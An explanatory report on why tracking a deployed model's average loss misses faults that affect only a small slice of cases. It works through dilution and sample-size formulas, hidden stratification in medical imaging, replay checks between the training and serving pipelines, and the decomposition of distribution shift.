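# Why average loss misses small but harmful faults in deployed machine-learning models

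## What does a team see when it watches a deployed model's loss?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Once a hospital or company deploys a model, meaning it starts using the model on new cases, someone has to check that it still works. Usually, the team compares each prediction with what later happened, scores the error and plots the average score over time. This is easy to do and catches large breakdowns. It is much worse at catching a fault that spoils the predictions for a few cases in a hundred, because the many good predictions outweigh the few bad ones in the average. The average can also change for reasons unrelated to faults in the system, so a team that sees it rise still has to find the cause.

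*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for this monitoring as nascent. Tracking average loss is part of what the paper calls functionality monitoring, which measures whether a system continues to work as intended.

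### One prediction, from booking to score

Hospitals need to estimate how long each operation will take, because an estimate that is too short keeps staff late and patients waiting. *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* (Rosenthal, Perron and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that makes these estimates at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, where schedulers now see them in the electronic health record. The median time in the operating room there was 142 minutes, but the middle half of cases took between 89 and 226 minutes, so a scheduler who booked the median time for every patient would often be badly wrong.

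The raw data include the planned procedure codes, the surgeon, the room, the diagnosis and the patient's age. A program turns these records into features, which are the input values the model uses to make a prediction. Some features are copied directly from the record, while others have to be computed. The most influential features in the Pennsylvania model are the durations of past operations. To compute them, the program searches the previous two years for operations with the same combination of procedure codes, starting with the same surgeon at the same hospital and then widening the search. It needs at least five matches and averages up to the hundred most recent. If even the widest search finds too few, as happened for about 22% of cases, the program adds up standard times that hospital staff have assigned to each procedure. It replaces other missing numerical values with the median.

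The model turns the features into a prediction, say 150 minutes. (The software actually uses three models, for the time before, during and after the procedure, and adds their outputs.) The pipeline consists of all the code and data flows that collect the inputs, train the model and serve its predictions.

Suppose the patient leaves the room after 190 minutes. Practitioners call this true outcome the label or the ground truth. Software must then find the stored prediction, match it to the outcome and compute the loss, a number that measures how wrong one prediction was. In this case, the loss is 40 if it is the absolute error and 1,600 if it is the squared error. One miss of 120 minutes counts as much as three misses of 40 under the absolute error, but as much as nine under the squared error. Rosenthal and colleagues used the squared error to choose their model because they wanted fewer very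 large misses.

Matching predictions to outcomes is easy to overlook, but it takes engineering work of its own. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a framework for running models inside hospital record systems. The framework has a separate component for each model to extract its outcomes, then pairs those outcomes with the stored predictions and sends the pairs to a dashboard. A live metrics component can also fail, and Klaise and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*, point to the effort it takes to keep one from losing its state or getting out of sync.

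### The window and the threshold

One loss is of little use by itself, so the team averages many of them over a window, meaning a chosen run of predictions. For *n* predictions with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the aggregate loss is

$$\bar{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i$$

Teams usually judge a model that sorts cases into categories by its accuracy instead of its loss, but accuracy is the same kind of average. If each wrong answer scores 1 and each right answer scores 0, accuracy is one minus the mean score. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, reports that teams monitor performance mainly by comparing predictions with true outcomes, using standard measures such as accuracy and mean squared error.

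*Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) distinguishes averages taken over every prediction so far, over the last stretch of time, and over the last *k* predictions. The first changes more slowly as predictions accumulate. After 50,000 good cases, another 500 bad ones make up only about 1% of it, so most teams would want one of the other two, or would restart the count every day or month.

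Averaging loss over a longer window reduces random variation but makes a new problem harder to see. The Pennsylvania figures allow a rough estimate of both effects. Between January and April 2024, the hospital produced 8,728 usable test cases, or about 72 a day. The mean absolute error was 39.6 minutes and the root mean squared error was 61.0, which together imply that individual absolute errors had a standard deviation of about 46 minutes. If the cases are independent, a one-day average will typically differ from its long-run value by about five and a half minutes by chance, and a 1,000-case average by only about one and a half. But 1,000 cases take about two weeks to collect, so a problem that began yesterday affects at most about a fourteenth of them.

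Finally, the team picks a threshold, and the software sends an alert when the average crosses it. With a threshold of 45 minutes, the one-day average above would raise an alarm on roughly one day in six with nothing wrong. Raising the threshold stops the false alarms, but also some of the true ones. Engineers face the same trade-off when they set alerts on a model's input data. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, reports that simple checks let errors through while more sensitive ones flagged too much, and raises the question of how engineers could find a "Goldilocks" setting in between.

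So what the team has in front of it is a wavering line on a chart, with a straight line drawn somewhere above it.

### Outcomes that arrive late, for some cases only, or never

In surgery, the outcome arrives within hours, and in online advertising it arrives even sooner, because the user either clicks or doesn't. In many other uses, as Klaise and colleagues observe, outcomes are expensive to obtain, possibly unreliable and slow to come. Several engineers in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later version of the same interview study, said that their delays also varied unpredictably. One had no idea how well the models performed on live data, because feedback always came at least two weeks late. For that engineer, today's point on the chart describes predictions made at least two weeks ago, so it can't show the effect of a mistake that entered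 the pipeline this morning.

Delay also changes which cases the average covers. At two in the afternoon, the operations from that day whose durations are known are disproportionately short, and a model may well do better or worse on short operations than on long ones. Shankar and Parameswaran give another example, using a model that predicts whether New York taxi riders will tip well. If a power cut in the East Village stops the meters there from uploading, the average covers only the rest of the city but looks complete.

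Some outcomes are permanently missing from the average. Pennsylvania staff record the start and end of each stage by clicking a button or logging the time afterwards, and Rosenthal and colleagues excluded about 6% of cases because the times made no sense. They also excluded cancelled operations. This is reasonable in a study, but a live monitor that followed the same rule would miss cases wherever staff tend to forget the button. If they forget it mostly in one operating room, that room would be underrepresented in the average.

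In other systems, the model's output determines which outcomes anyone can observe. When a spam filter blocks a message, the user never sees it and so never reports that it was legitimate. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to engineering practice at Google, recommends exempting a small random share of traffic, such as 1%, from the filter and learning from what users do with those messages. This gives the team a clean sample but lets through a little more spam.

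When outcomes are missing, a team can only estimate the loss. Shankar and Parameswaran sketch one way to do it. Suppose the taxi model was right on 80% of training rides in the Financial District and 50% in Midtown, and the live system has just handled 100 rides in the Financial District and 500 in Midtown. The expected accuracy is (0.8 × 100 + 0.5 × 500) / 600, or 55%. This estimate changes with the mix of rides, but a bug that ruins the Midtown predictions would not affect it, because the 50% comes from the training data.

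### Crashes and silent failures

An ordinary software bug often causes a visible error. If a scheduling program queries a deleted table, it stops and returns an error message, and an engineer investigates. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), which deals with the shared code that programmers use to build neural networks, separates such crash bugs from silent bugs, which have no immediate or obvious symptom. It explains that silent bugs are hard to find because no universal rule separates right outputs from wrong ones, since what counts as right depends on the function, the input and the context. The same explanation applies to deployed models, where a prediction of 150 minutes looks the same whether the pipeline behind it is sound or broken.

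Traditional programs have silent bugs too, such as a payroll system that keeps running with last year's tax rates, but Zinkevich holds that they are more common in machine-learning systems. For example, a table that feeds the model may stop updating, and the system will still behave reasonably well while it slowly gets worse. Or a feature that was present for 90% of cases may suddenly be present for only 60%.

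The Pennsylvania design shows how such a failure could happen, though nothing in the study suggests that one did. The search for past operations depends on the order of the procedure codes, so it can treat two similar operations as different if someone enters their codes in a different order. If an update to the booking software changed that order for one surgical specialty, the search would find too few matches and fall back on the standard times, and the model would still return a plausible number. Every component would have worked as programmed. In the study, the model came within 30 minutes of the true duration in 59% of cases with a history and 35% of cases without one. Part of that difference is probably because rare operations are harder to predict anyway, but the affected specialty would very likely still get worse estimates. The loss chart would show a slight rise in a line that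 already fluctuates.

Such a rise can come from a fault, which is an error in data, code or configuration that makes some predictions worse than the system was built to give. The scrambled codes are a fault, and because they cause no crash or error message, they are also a silent failure.

Drift is a change in the world, after training, that alters the inputs or the relation between inputs and outcomes. Shankar and Parameswaran give a taxi example of each kind, and neither involves a mistake by anyone. On New Year's Eve, more rides start near Times Square, which changes the inputs. In a recession, the same riders tip less, so the same inputs lead to different outcomes.

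The generalisation gap is the expected difference between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. It exists even when nothing is wrong, because any model fits some chance patterns in its training examples.

Training-serving skew is a difference between training and live use in how a model performs or how its inputs are computed. Zinkevich traces it to different handling of data in the two settings, changes in the data between them, and feedback loops, so the term overlaps with both fault and drift. For example, a surgeon's recent caseload might be computed from a complete archive in training but from a feed running a week behind in live use.

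A slice is a subset of cases that share a property, such as operations in one operating room or the 22% of operations without a usable history. Faults often affect a slice, while the aggregate loss is computed over all cases.

### The claim

This report examines Lundberg and colleagues' (2019) version of the argument that average loss lets many faults through, from *Explainable AI for Trees*, a preprint published in a journal the following year. The paper is mainly about explaining the predictions of tree-based models, which reach a prediction through a series of splits on feature values. The Pennsylvania model is of this type. One of the paper's demonstrations simulated deployment at two hospitals, again with a model of how long procedures take, and covered 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features. It compared an ordinary monitoring chart, which showed the squared error averaged over the nearest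 1,000 cases, with a method that divides the loss among the input features.

They think teams need that method because a bug in a deployed model typically changes a performance measure that was already fluctuating, rather than crashing the software. When the measure moves, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a problem with a feature, expected generalisation error, or random noise. They conclude, citing Zinkevich's guide, that many bugs in machine-learning pipelines can go undetected, even in core software at top technology companies.

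## How can a fault do serious harm and leave the average almost unchanged?

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues deliberately introduced a bug. Two-thirds of the way through the hospital dataset, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13, a typical pipeline mistake, so the model received the wrong room for every later operation in either one. The bug was not visible in the chart of overall loss. Most operations presumably took place in other rooms, where the bug did not affect the predictions.

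### The dilution formula

Suppose a fault hits a share *p* of cases, raises their loss by Δ on average, and changes nothing else. Out of *n* cases, it hits *pn*, and together these add *pn*Δ to the total loss. Dividing by *n* gives the expected change in the average:

$$\bar{L}_{\text{after}} - \bar{L}_{\text{before}} = \frac{pn\,\Delta}{n} = p\,\Delta$$

A fault that affects one case in 200 therefore changes the average loss by only one two-hundredth of its average effect on those cases. Companies use the same relation in A/B tests, where they show two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes estimating the effect on the users who encountered the change, then multiplying it by their share of all users.

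A fault raises the average loss by the share of cases it affects multiplied by the average increase in those cases. A rise of 0.0015 could therefore mean that loss rose by 0.3 in 0.5% of cases, or by 0.003 in half of all cases. The first might be an emergency for the people affected, while nobody would notice the second.

### How many cases it takes to notice

We can find out how long a small rise stays hidden by comparing two windows of *n* cases each, one before the fault and one after. The standard deviation of the individual losses, σ, measures how widely they scatter around their average. If the cases are independent, the average of *n* losses varies by chance with a standard deviation of σ/√n, called its standard error. The variances of the two averages add, so the difference between them has a standard error of √(2σ²/n).

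A two-sided 5% test raises an alarm when the difference, in either direction, exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With no fault, chance alone produces a difference that large 5% of the time. If a fault shifted the true difference to exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference would land beyond the threshold only about half the time. For an 80% chance of an alarm, the shift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. So the test needs

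$$p\,\Delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

and solving for *n* gives the number of cases in each window:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{(p\,\Delta)^2}$$

The 80% is the detection power, and it is a common choice according to *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023). *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) treats this calculation as the standard one for independent data and two equal-sized groups with the same σ. The calculation divides by the square of *p*Δ, so a fault that affects half as many cases takes four times as much data to detect.

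If a service makes 10,000 predictions a day and a fault raises the loss by 0.3 on 0.5% of them, the average loss rises by 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0015. With a standard deviation of σ = 0.6 in the loss per prediction, one day's average has a standard error of 0.6/√10,000 = 0.006, four times the size of the shift. A team that compared the day before the fault with the day after would get an alarm about 5.4% of the time, against 5% without a fault.

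For 80% power, the formula gives 2 × 2.8² × 0.36 / 0.0015², or about 2.5 million cases per window. At 10,000 a day, the second window takes 251 days to fill. By then the fault has spoiled about 12,500 predictions, and other changes in the world have probably moved the average too. A team that checks the chart every day instead of waiting runs the test many times, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

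If the team could look only at the cases the fault affects, their average loss would change by the full 0.3, and the formula would give 2 × 2.8² × 0.36 / 0.3², or 63 cases. The service handles 50 such cases a day, so the window would fill in about a day and a quarter.

The second method needs 40,000 times fewer cases, or 1/*p*², but the relevant cases arrive only 1/200 as often. The saving in time is the ratio of the two waits. If σₐ is the standard deviation of loss among the affected cases, that ratio is

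$$\frac{\text{days, all cases}}{\text{days, affected cases only}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{p\,\sigma_a^2}$$

When the two variances are equal, this is simply 1/*p*, which here is 200.

The variances inside and outside the affected group are often unequal, and then leaving out unaffected users can reduce the required sample by much less than the 1/*p* rule predicts, where *p* is the share of users affected. *Practical Guide to Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Kohavi, Henne and Sommerfield, 2007) considers a shop where 5% of visitors buy something and the owner wants to detect a change of one-twentieth in that rate. Analysing every visitor requires just under 500,000 of them. If the change affects only the checkout page, which 10% of visitors reach, the owner can leave out everyone else and needs 256,000 visitors to the site. That is about a 1.9-fold reduction, whereas the 1/*p* rule predicts a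 tenfold one. Visitors who never reach the checkout all score zero, so they add very little noise, while about half of those who reach it buy, which makes their outcomes as variable as yes-or-no outcomes can be.

The same would apply to a model whose fault affected cases that were already much harder to predict than the rest. The saving can then shrink to zero, but it can't become negative, because the overall variance σ² is always at least *p*σₐ².

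A hospital handles fewer cases, so detecting a fault from the average takes far longer. The Pennsylvania figures implied about 72 cases a day, with absolute errors that have a standard deviation of about 46 minutes. If scrambled procedure codes added 20 minutes to the typical error in a specialty with 3% of the operations, the average would rise by 0.6 minutes. Detecting that rise would take about 92,000 cases in each window, or three and a half years of surgery. If the hospital monitored that specialty alone, each window would need 83 operations, or a little over five weeks.

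All of this assumes that the team knows which slice of the data to check. Otherwise, it has to search many slices, and the search also produces false alarms.

### Gains that cancel the damage

Given enough data and a stable world, a diluted fault will eventually show up in the average, unless the change that caused it also made other cases better. Suppose a team retrains its model, and the new version has lower loss nearly everywhere but misreads a feature for one country. Loss rises by 0.3 on the 2% of cases from that country, which adds 0.006 to the average. Loss falls by a little over 0.006 on each of the other 98%, which cancels the increase. The net change is in the denominator of the sample-size formula, and because it is now zero, no number of cases is enough to detect the fault from the average.

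Similarly, updating a language model can make many of its right answers wrong while barely changing its accuracy. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave the same questions to old and new versions of several small open models and counted the answers that went from right to wrong. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, accuracy on 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions fell by 0.6 percentage points, or about 18 questions. But 277 of the 951 right answers became wrong, so about 259 wrong answers must have become right. Between two versions of Mistral's model, accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points even though 234 of 826 right answers became wrong.

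Some of those lost answers were probably lucky guesses. The old models were right on fewer than a third of the questions, and the losses were mostly answers in which the old model had low confidence. On school-level arithmetic problems, the older Qwen model had 1,196 right answers, and its successor got only 31 of those wrong. So the number of answers that change between right and wrong while the average stays steady depends a lot on how well the model performs on the material, and 277 is closer to an upper bound on the real damage than an estimate of it.

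### Errors that count the same and cost different amounts

An average can also stay flat while the errors behind it become more harmful. Suppose a model reads 10,000 chest X-rays and makes 200 mistakes, missing 10 cases of disease and raising 190 false alarms. After a fault, it misses 40 cases and raises 160 false alarms. It still makes 200 mistakes, so its accuracy is still 98%. But if a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does 100, total harm has risen from 1,190 units to 4,160, about 3.5 times as much.

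Accuracy can hide a harmful fault because it counts every wrong answer equally. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025), a trade-press preview of a conference talk, reports that nine tools for spotting a collapsed lung had accuracies between 79.5% and 93.9% on 394 X-rays. Their sensitivity, the share of real cases that a tool finds, ranged from 54.3% to 92.5%, so the least sensitive tool missed nearly half the collapsed lungs.

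A team can choose a loss that weights errors by the harm they do, if it knows how harmful each error is. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) did this for medical advice from language models. The study used 100 cases based on real questions from doctors to specialists and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response. Physicians rated how much harm would follow from doing each inappropriate one or leaving out each appropriate one, and the scores gave severe errors more weight than mild ones. Following the advice to the letter could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. The weighting took 12,747 expert ratings. A hospital could hardly repeat that for each day's live traffic, so most monitors will go on using a loss that doesn't account for how harmful each error is.

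### Harm that the loss does not measure

More than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, where the model left out something the patient needed. A loss that scores only the statements in a model's output would miss all of these. *IatroBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, scores the two kinds of harm separately, from 0 to 3 for dangerous statements and from 0 to 4 for missing help. A flat refusal to engage scores 4 for missing help. Wu and colleagues had already counted omissions, so *IatroBench* overstates a real gap when it describes dangerous statements as what all current AI safety benchmarks measure.

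Say a service gives 1,000 answers a day, with an average score of 0.10 for dangerous statements, where lower is better. A faulty filter then turns 50 ordinary answers into refusals, so 50 people get no help. A refusal contains no dangerous statement, so it scores 0. The average falls to 0.095, which looks like a 5% improvement.

Commercial measures can mislead in the same direction. Kohavi and Longbotham warn against judging a search engine in the short term by its market share, because a worse engine makes people issue more queries before they find an answer. If users normally need two queries and a ranking bug makes a tenth of them need three, queries per user rise by 5%. A team that took this rise as an improvement would only become more confident in that wrong conclusion as it collected more data.

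### Hidden stratification in medical imaging

The best-known evidence that averages conceal dangerous weaknesses comes from radiology. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a common situation in which the cases under one label fall into distinct subsets, nobody has recorded which case belongs to which subset, and the model does badly on some of the subsets. The paper calls this hidden stratification.

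Their most worrying example is again the collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the errors of an existing model trained on 112,120 public chest X-rays and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present.

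AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with the disease above one without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had apparently learned to look for the drain. About 80% of the cases had one, so the overall figure mostly described patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The other 20% were untreated patients, whose lives could depend on the reading.

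For hip fractures, the researchers listed the subtypes in advance and had a radiologist label each image. The model found 98.1% of the 643 fractures, but 91.1% of the cervical ones (fractures through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of those with subtle signs. From these percentages, the model missed about 12 fractures, 7 of them cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. The counts are small, particularly for subtle fractures, of which the model missed about four out of 38.

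Unlike the swapped operating rooms, these weaknesses were in the model from the day its training ended. They affect both last month's loss and this month's, so a team that compares the two has no rise to detect, however many cases it collects. The average would move only if the mix of patients changed, for instance if a hospital began using the tool mainly on people who had not yet seen a doctor.

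Better training can remove a particular weakness. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model trained to recognise 124 findings, including chest drains. On 2,557 studies, its AUC for pneumothorax without a drain was not worse than its overall AUC by more than 0.05, the margin the researchers had set. Several of the researchers worked for the company that sells the model, though Oakden-Rayner was also a co-author. The test included only 65 simple pneumothoraces without a drain, and its images came from the same population as the training data. Still, the result is decent evidence that labelling a subset during training helps with that subset.

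Measuring accuracy separately on known subsets doesn't help with subsets that nobody has thought of. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to sort images into 15 groups by their appearance and the model's predictions. A model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays was around 90% accurate in most groups but below 60% in some. Dividing the same patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex revealed no group with accuracy that low.

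In a test on 68,496 skin-lesion images, the algorithm found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model was right only 5% of the time. The roughly 700 errors in this group lowered overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. The method may explain part of this concentration of errors. Nearly all of them must have been benign lesions that the model called malignant, and an algorithm that groups images partly by prediction will tend to group such errors together.

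*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li et al., 2026) also reports large gaps on current medical image collections. On skin images, a training method intended to protect groups on which models do poorly reached 68.7% accuracy averaged over seven diagnoses, but 26.8% in the worst group by age, sex or place on the body. The two figures are averaged differently, so the gap between them isn't due only to the groups. On chest X-rays, the same method scored 89.5% on average and 77.7% in the worst group. The paper's main concern is that hospitals often lack the records needed to form such groups, in which case nobody can compute the worst-group accuracy.

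### When it is right to ignore a small average effect

Engineers have limited time, so there is a good argument for ignoring a fault that barely changes the average loss. If the loss measures real harm, and harm adds up across people, then *p*Δ is the fault's average harm per prediction, and a tiny *p*Δ means little harm. In the earlier example, the fault adds 15 units of loss a day. If a unit is worth ten cents, the fault costs about $550 a year, and a fix that took an engineer a week would take years to pay for itself.

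Some of the evidence above supports this view. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where a model's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. They judged this gap unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. An imperfect system may also be much better than none. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of their cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst model they tested.

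Sending risky requests back to the old version of a model can lose as many correct answers as it recovers. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests in three trials. In one, a signal based on comparing the versions recovered 26.7% of the correct answers lost in the update, but accuracy fell by 0.3 points because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one had right. In another, the gains and losses cancelled out. Only the third produced a clear gain, of 1.8 points, on a set of just 164 programming problems.

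The argument holds only if the loss measures harm fairly, which it didn't for the missed diagnoses or the refusals, and if a small total harm is also small for each person affected. Fifteen units of loss a day could mean slightly worse film recommendations for 50 users or untreated collapsed lungs in 15 patients. The number of predictions also matters. At a billion predictions a day, the same *p*Δ would add 1.5 million units of loss. Some faults, such as a swapped pair of labels, are so easy to fix that even a small harm justifies the work.

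A team can weigh these things only if it knows that the fault exists, whom it affects and how badly. In the example with 10,000 predictions a day, a team watching only the average would need 251 days to detect even that something had changed. Until then, it couldn't choose whether to ignore the fault because it wouldn't know about it.

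## Why is it hard to tell a bug from a normal generalisation gap or from noise?

Even when the average loss has clearly risen, that number alone doesn't show whether the cause is a fault in the pipeline, the ordinary gap between training data and new data, a change in the world, or chance. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run such systems at six organisations. In five of the seven, participants found it easy to notice a shift in their data but hard to tell a technical failure from a harmless change. One team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a configuration change in how source data entered the system.

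### Splitting the gap between training and live loss

Zinkevich suggests taking two more measurements between training loss and live loss. Held-out data come from the same period as the training data, but the team keeps them out of training. Next-day data come from after that period, and the team scores them offline, without the live system. The full gap is then a sum of three smaller ones:

$$L_{\text{live}} - L_{\text{train}} = (L_{\text{held-out}} - L_{\text{train}}) + (L_{\text{next-day}} - L_{\text{held-out}}) + (L_{\text{live}} - L_{\text{next-day}})$$

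Suppose the four losses are 0.250, 0.280, 0.295 and 0.310. The team measures each on 10,000 separate cases, and individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is then 0.006 for each average and about 0.0085 for the difference between two averages.

| Step | Gap | Gap in standard errors | Normal in a healthy system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to held-out | 0.030 | 3.5 | Yes |
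| Held-out to next-day | 0.015 | 1.8 | Yes, unless it is large |
| Next-day to live | 0.015 | 1.8 | No |

The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on training data and its error on held-out data. It always exists and can be the most visible feature of a monitoring chart. In the hospital simulation in *Explainable AI for Trees*, the squared error rose when the training year ended and deployment began, which the paper attributes to the expected difference between training and test error. This harmless rise was visible on the chart, but the effect of the actual bug, swapped operating rooms, was not.

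The performance gap between held-out and next-day data also always exists, because conditions change after the training data end. Zinkevich adds that a large gap may mean some features are time-sensitive and are making the model worse.

A gap between a model's results on next-day data and on live data probably indicates an engineering error rather than a normal generalisation gap. The model is the same and only the software that feeds it has changed, so a given case should get exactly the same prediction offline and live.

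In the example, the harmless gap of 0.030 is the only one that clearly isn't chance. Even with no fault, a gap of 0.015 or more in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. Zinkevich writes elsewhere in the guide that ten thousand examples are enough to estimate a filter's performance quite accurately. That is reasonable for a single average, which here would usually be within 0.012 of its long-run value. But the team would need about 25,000 cases for each average to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.015 between two of them.

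### The replay check

The team can avoid most of this uncertainty by running the same cases through both the live system and the training pipeline. For a small share of requests, the live system saves the features it used and the prediction it made. Later, the team rebuilds the features for those cases with the training pipeline, runs the same version of the model on them and compares the two predictions. In a system that works correctly, every difference is zero. Each case is compared only with itself, so it doesn't matter that some cases are harder to predict than others. The team also doesn't have to wait for outcomes.

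If a fault changes the prediction in a share *p* of cases, the probability that *m* replayed cases include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

Replaying 321 cases gives an 80% chance of finding a fault that affects 0.5% of cases. In the earlier example, average loss needed 2.5 million cases per window to give the same chance. Zinkevich reports that Google teams who compared their training and serving features in this way were sometimes surprised by the results.

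A mismatch can still occur without a bug. If a feature counts the comments on a document, for example, the count may have grown between the live prediction and the replay. Zinkevich recommends logging the feature's value when the system uses it or, if the table that holds the feature changes slowly, keeping an hourly or daily copy of the table.

More seriously, the check finds only disagreements between the two paths. Suppose someone swaps the labels of two operating rooms in the hospital's database. Both paths read the wrong room and return the same wrong estimate, so the replay shows no difference. Zinkevich also advises teams to use the same code for training and serving wherever they can. This removes one cause of skew, but an error in the shared code will then affect both sides equally, and the check will miss it.

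The check also assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, and language models often don't. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a "temperature" of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which ought to make the output repeatable. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the output can still depend on whether the server handles a request alone or in a batch with others. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one the software picks, and the model then continues the text from a different token.

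Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributes most of the inconsistency that users see to varying server load, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed controls only the randomness in choosing tokens (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). In a small test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave the same output alone, in a batch of 32 and in two batches of 128, but in a batch of 8 the text changed at the 58th token. Because the test used only one prompt, it can't show how often this happens.

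A team with such a model first has to measure how often healthy replays disagree. If they disagree 2% of the time and a fault raises that to 2.5%, the team needs about 14,000 replays from before the fault and 14,000 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change, instead of 321. That is still far better than watching the average loss. The team can also reduce the disagreement itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found almost no variation when the model used 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the usual 16-bit ones but take twice the memory. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems whose custom chip code gives identical outputs even when the batches change.

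### Noise that more data does not remove

The team still has to compare averages over time to detect changes in the world and errors that both paths share. The sampling noise in those averages shrinks as the number of cases grows, but other kinds of noise don't.

Zinkevich notes that a deep model can reach a different solution each time a team trains it, because training is random, and that this makes it hard to judge whether a change to the system had a real effect. The difference in the model's results lasts until the next retraining, so it appears on a chart as a step, as would a bug released the same day. Training several copies with different random seeds shows how large such steps usually are.

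Weekends, holidays and sales campaigns also change who uses a service and what they do. Outcomes that arrive late keep changing the most recent points on the chart.

Calendar effects set a floor on the noise because they act on a whole day's cases at once. If τ is the standard deviation of the day effect, and each day has *n* cases, the variance of one day's average is

$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

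More cases per day shrink only the second term. In the earlier example, with 10,000 predictions a day and no day effect, each window had to last 251 days. A modest day effect of τ = 0.01 raises that to 948 days. With a hundred times as much traffic, each window would still have to last 699 days, and with unlimited traffic, 697.

Day effects also weaken the evidence from the gap of 0.015 between next-day and live loss. If the two measurements come from different days, the gap is only 0.9 standard errors instead of 1.8. A team can remove some of this noise by comparing Mondays with Mondays, and nearly all of it by measuring both losses on the same day. Better alarm rules help with some patterns, but they still rely on the same noisy average.

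### Did the cases change, or did the same cases get harder?

When a rise in average loss is too large to be noise, a team that has outcomes for the new cases can look for its causes. Suppose 80% of the training cases were routine, with an average loss of 0.2, and 20% were complex, with an average loss of 0.4. In live use, half the cases are complex, and their average loss has risen to 0.5. The overall average has risen from 0.24 to 0.35, partly because the mix of cases changed and partly because predictions on complex cases got worse.

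Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a formula for the split. Let *P* be the training distribution and *Q* the live one, and let *R_P*(*x*) and *R_Q*(*x*) be the average loss in each on cases with inputs *x*. Comparing *R_P* and *R_Q* makes sense only for inputs that occur in both places, so they define a shared distribution *S*, with density

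$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

and write the change in average loss as

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more of the known hard cases}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{same inputs, different loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs rare or absent in training}}$$

In the example, *S* is about 68% routine cases, and the terms come to 0.023, 0.032 and 0.055. The first and third terms add up to the 0.078 of the rise that comes from the change in mix, and the second is the 0.032 that comes from the changed relation between inputs and outcomes. With real data, the researchers can't draw cases from *S* directly, so they train a second model to predict whether a case came from the training or the live data. They then give more weight to training cases that resemble live ones and to live cases that resemble training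 ones.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on West Virginia census data to predict whether a person had a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The changed relation between inputs and outcome accounted for 6.3 percentage points of the drop, with a standard error of about one point, and the two input terms together accounted for about two points. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which tends to be higher in Maryland. A new model trained with education included reached 70% in Maryland. In another test, they trained only on people aged 25 or under, and inputs that were rare or absent in training accounted for almost the whole drop, 17.2 points.

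The study also examined a training method that is supposed to make the model represent satellite images from different periods in similar ways. The method reduced the accuracy lost to changed inputs from about 7.4 points to 1.7. But the accuracy lost to a changed relation between inputs and labels rose from roughly zero to 5.3 points, so the model did little better overall.

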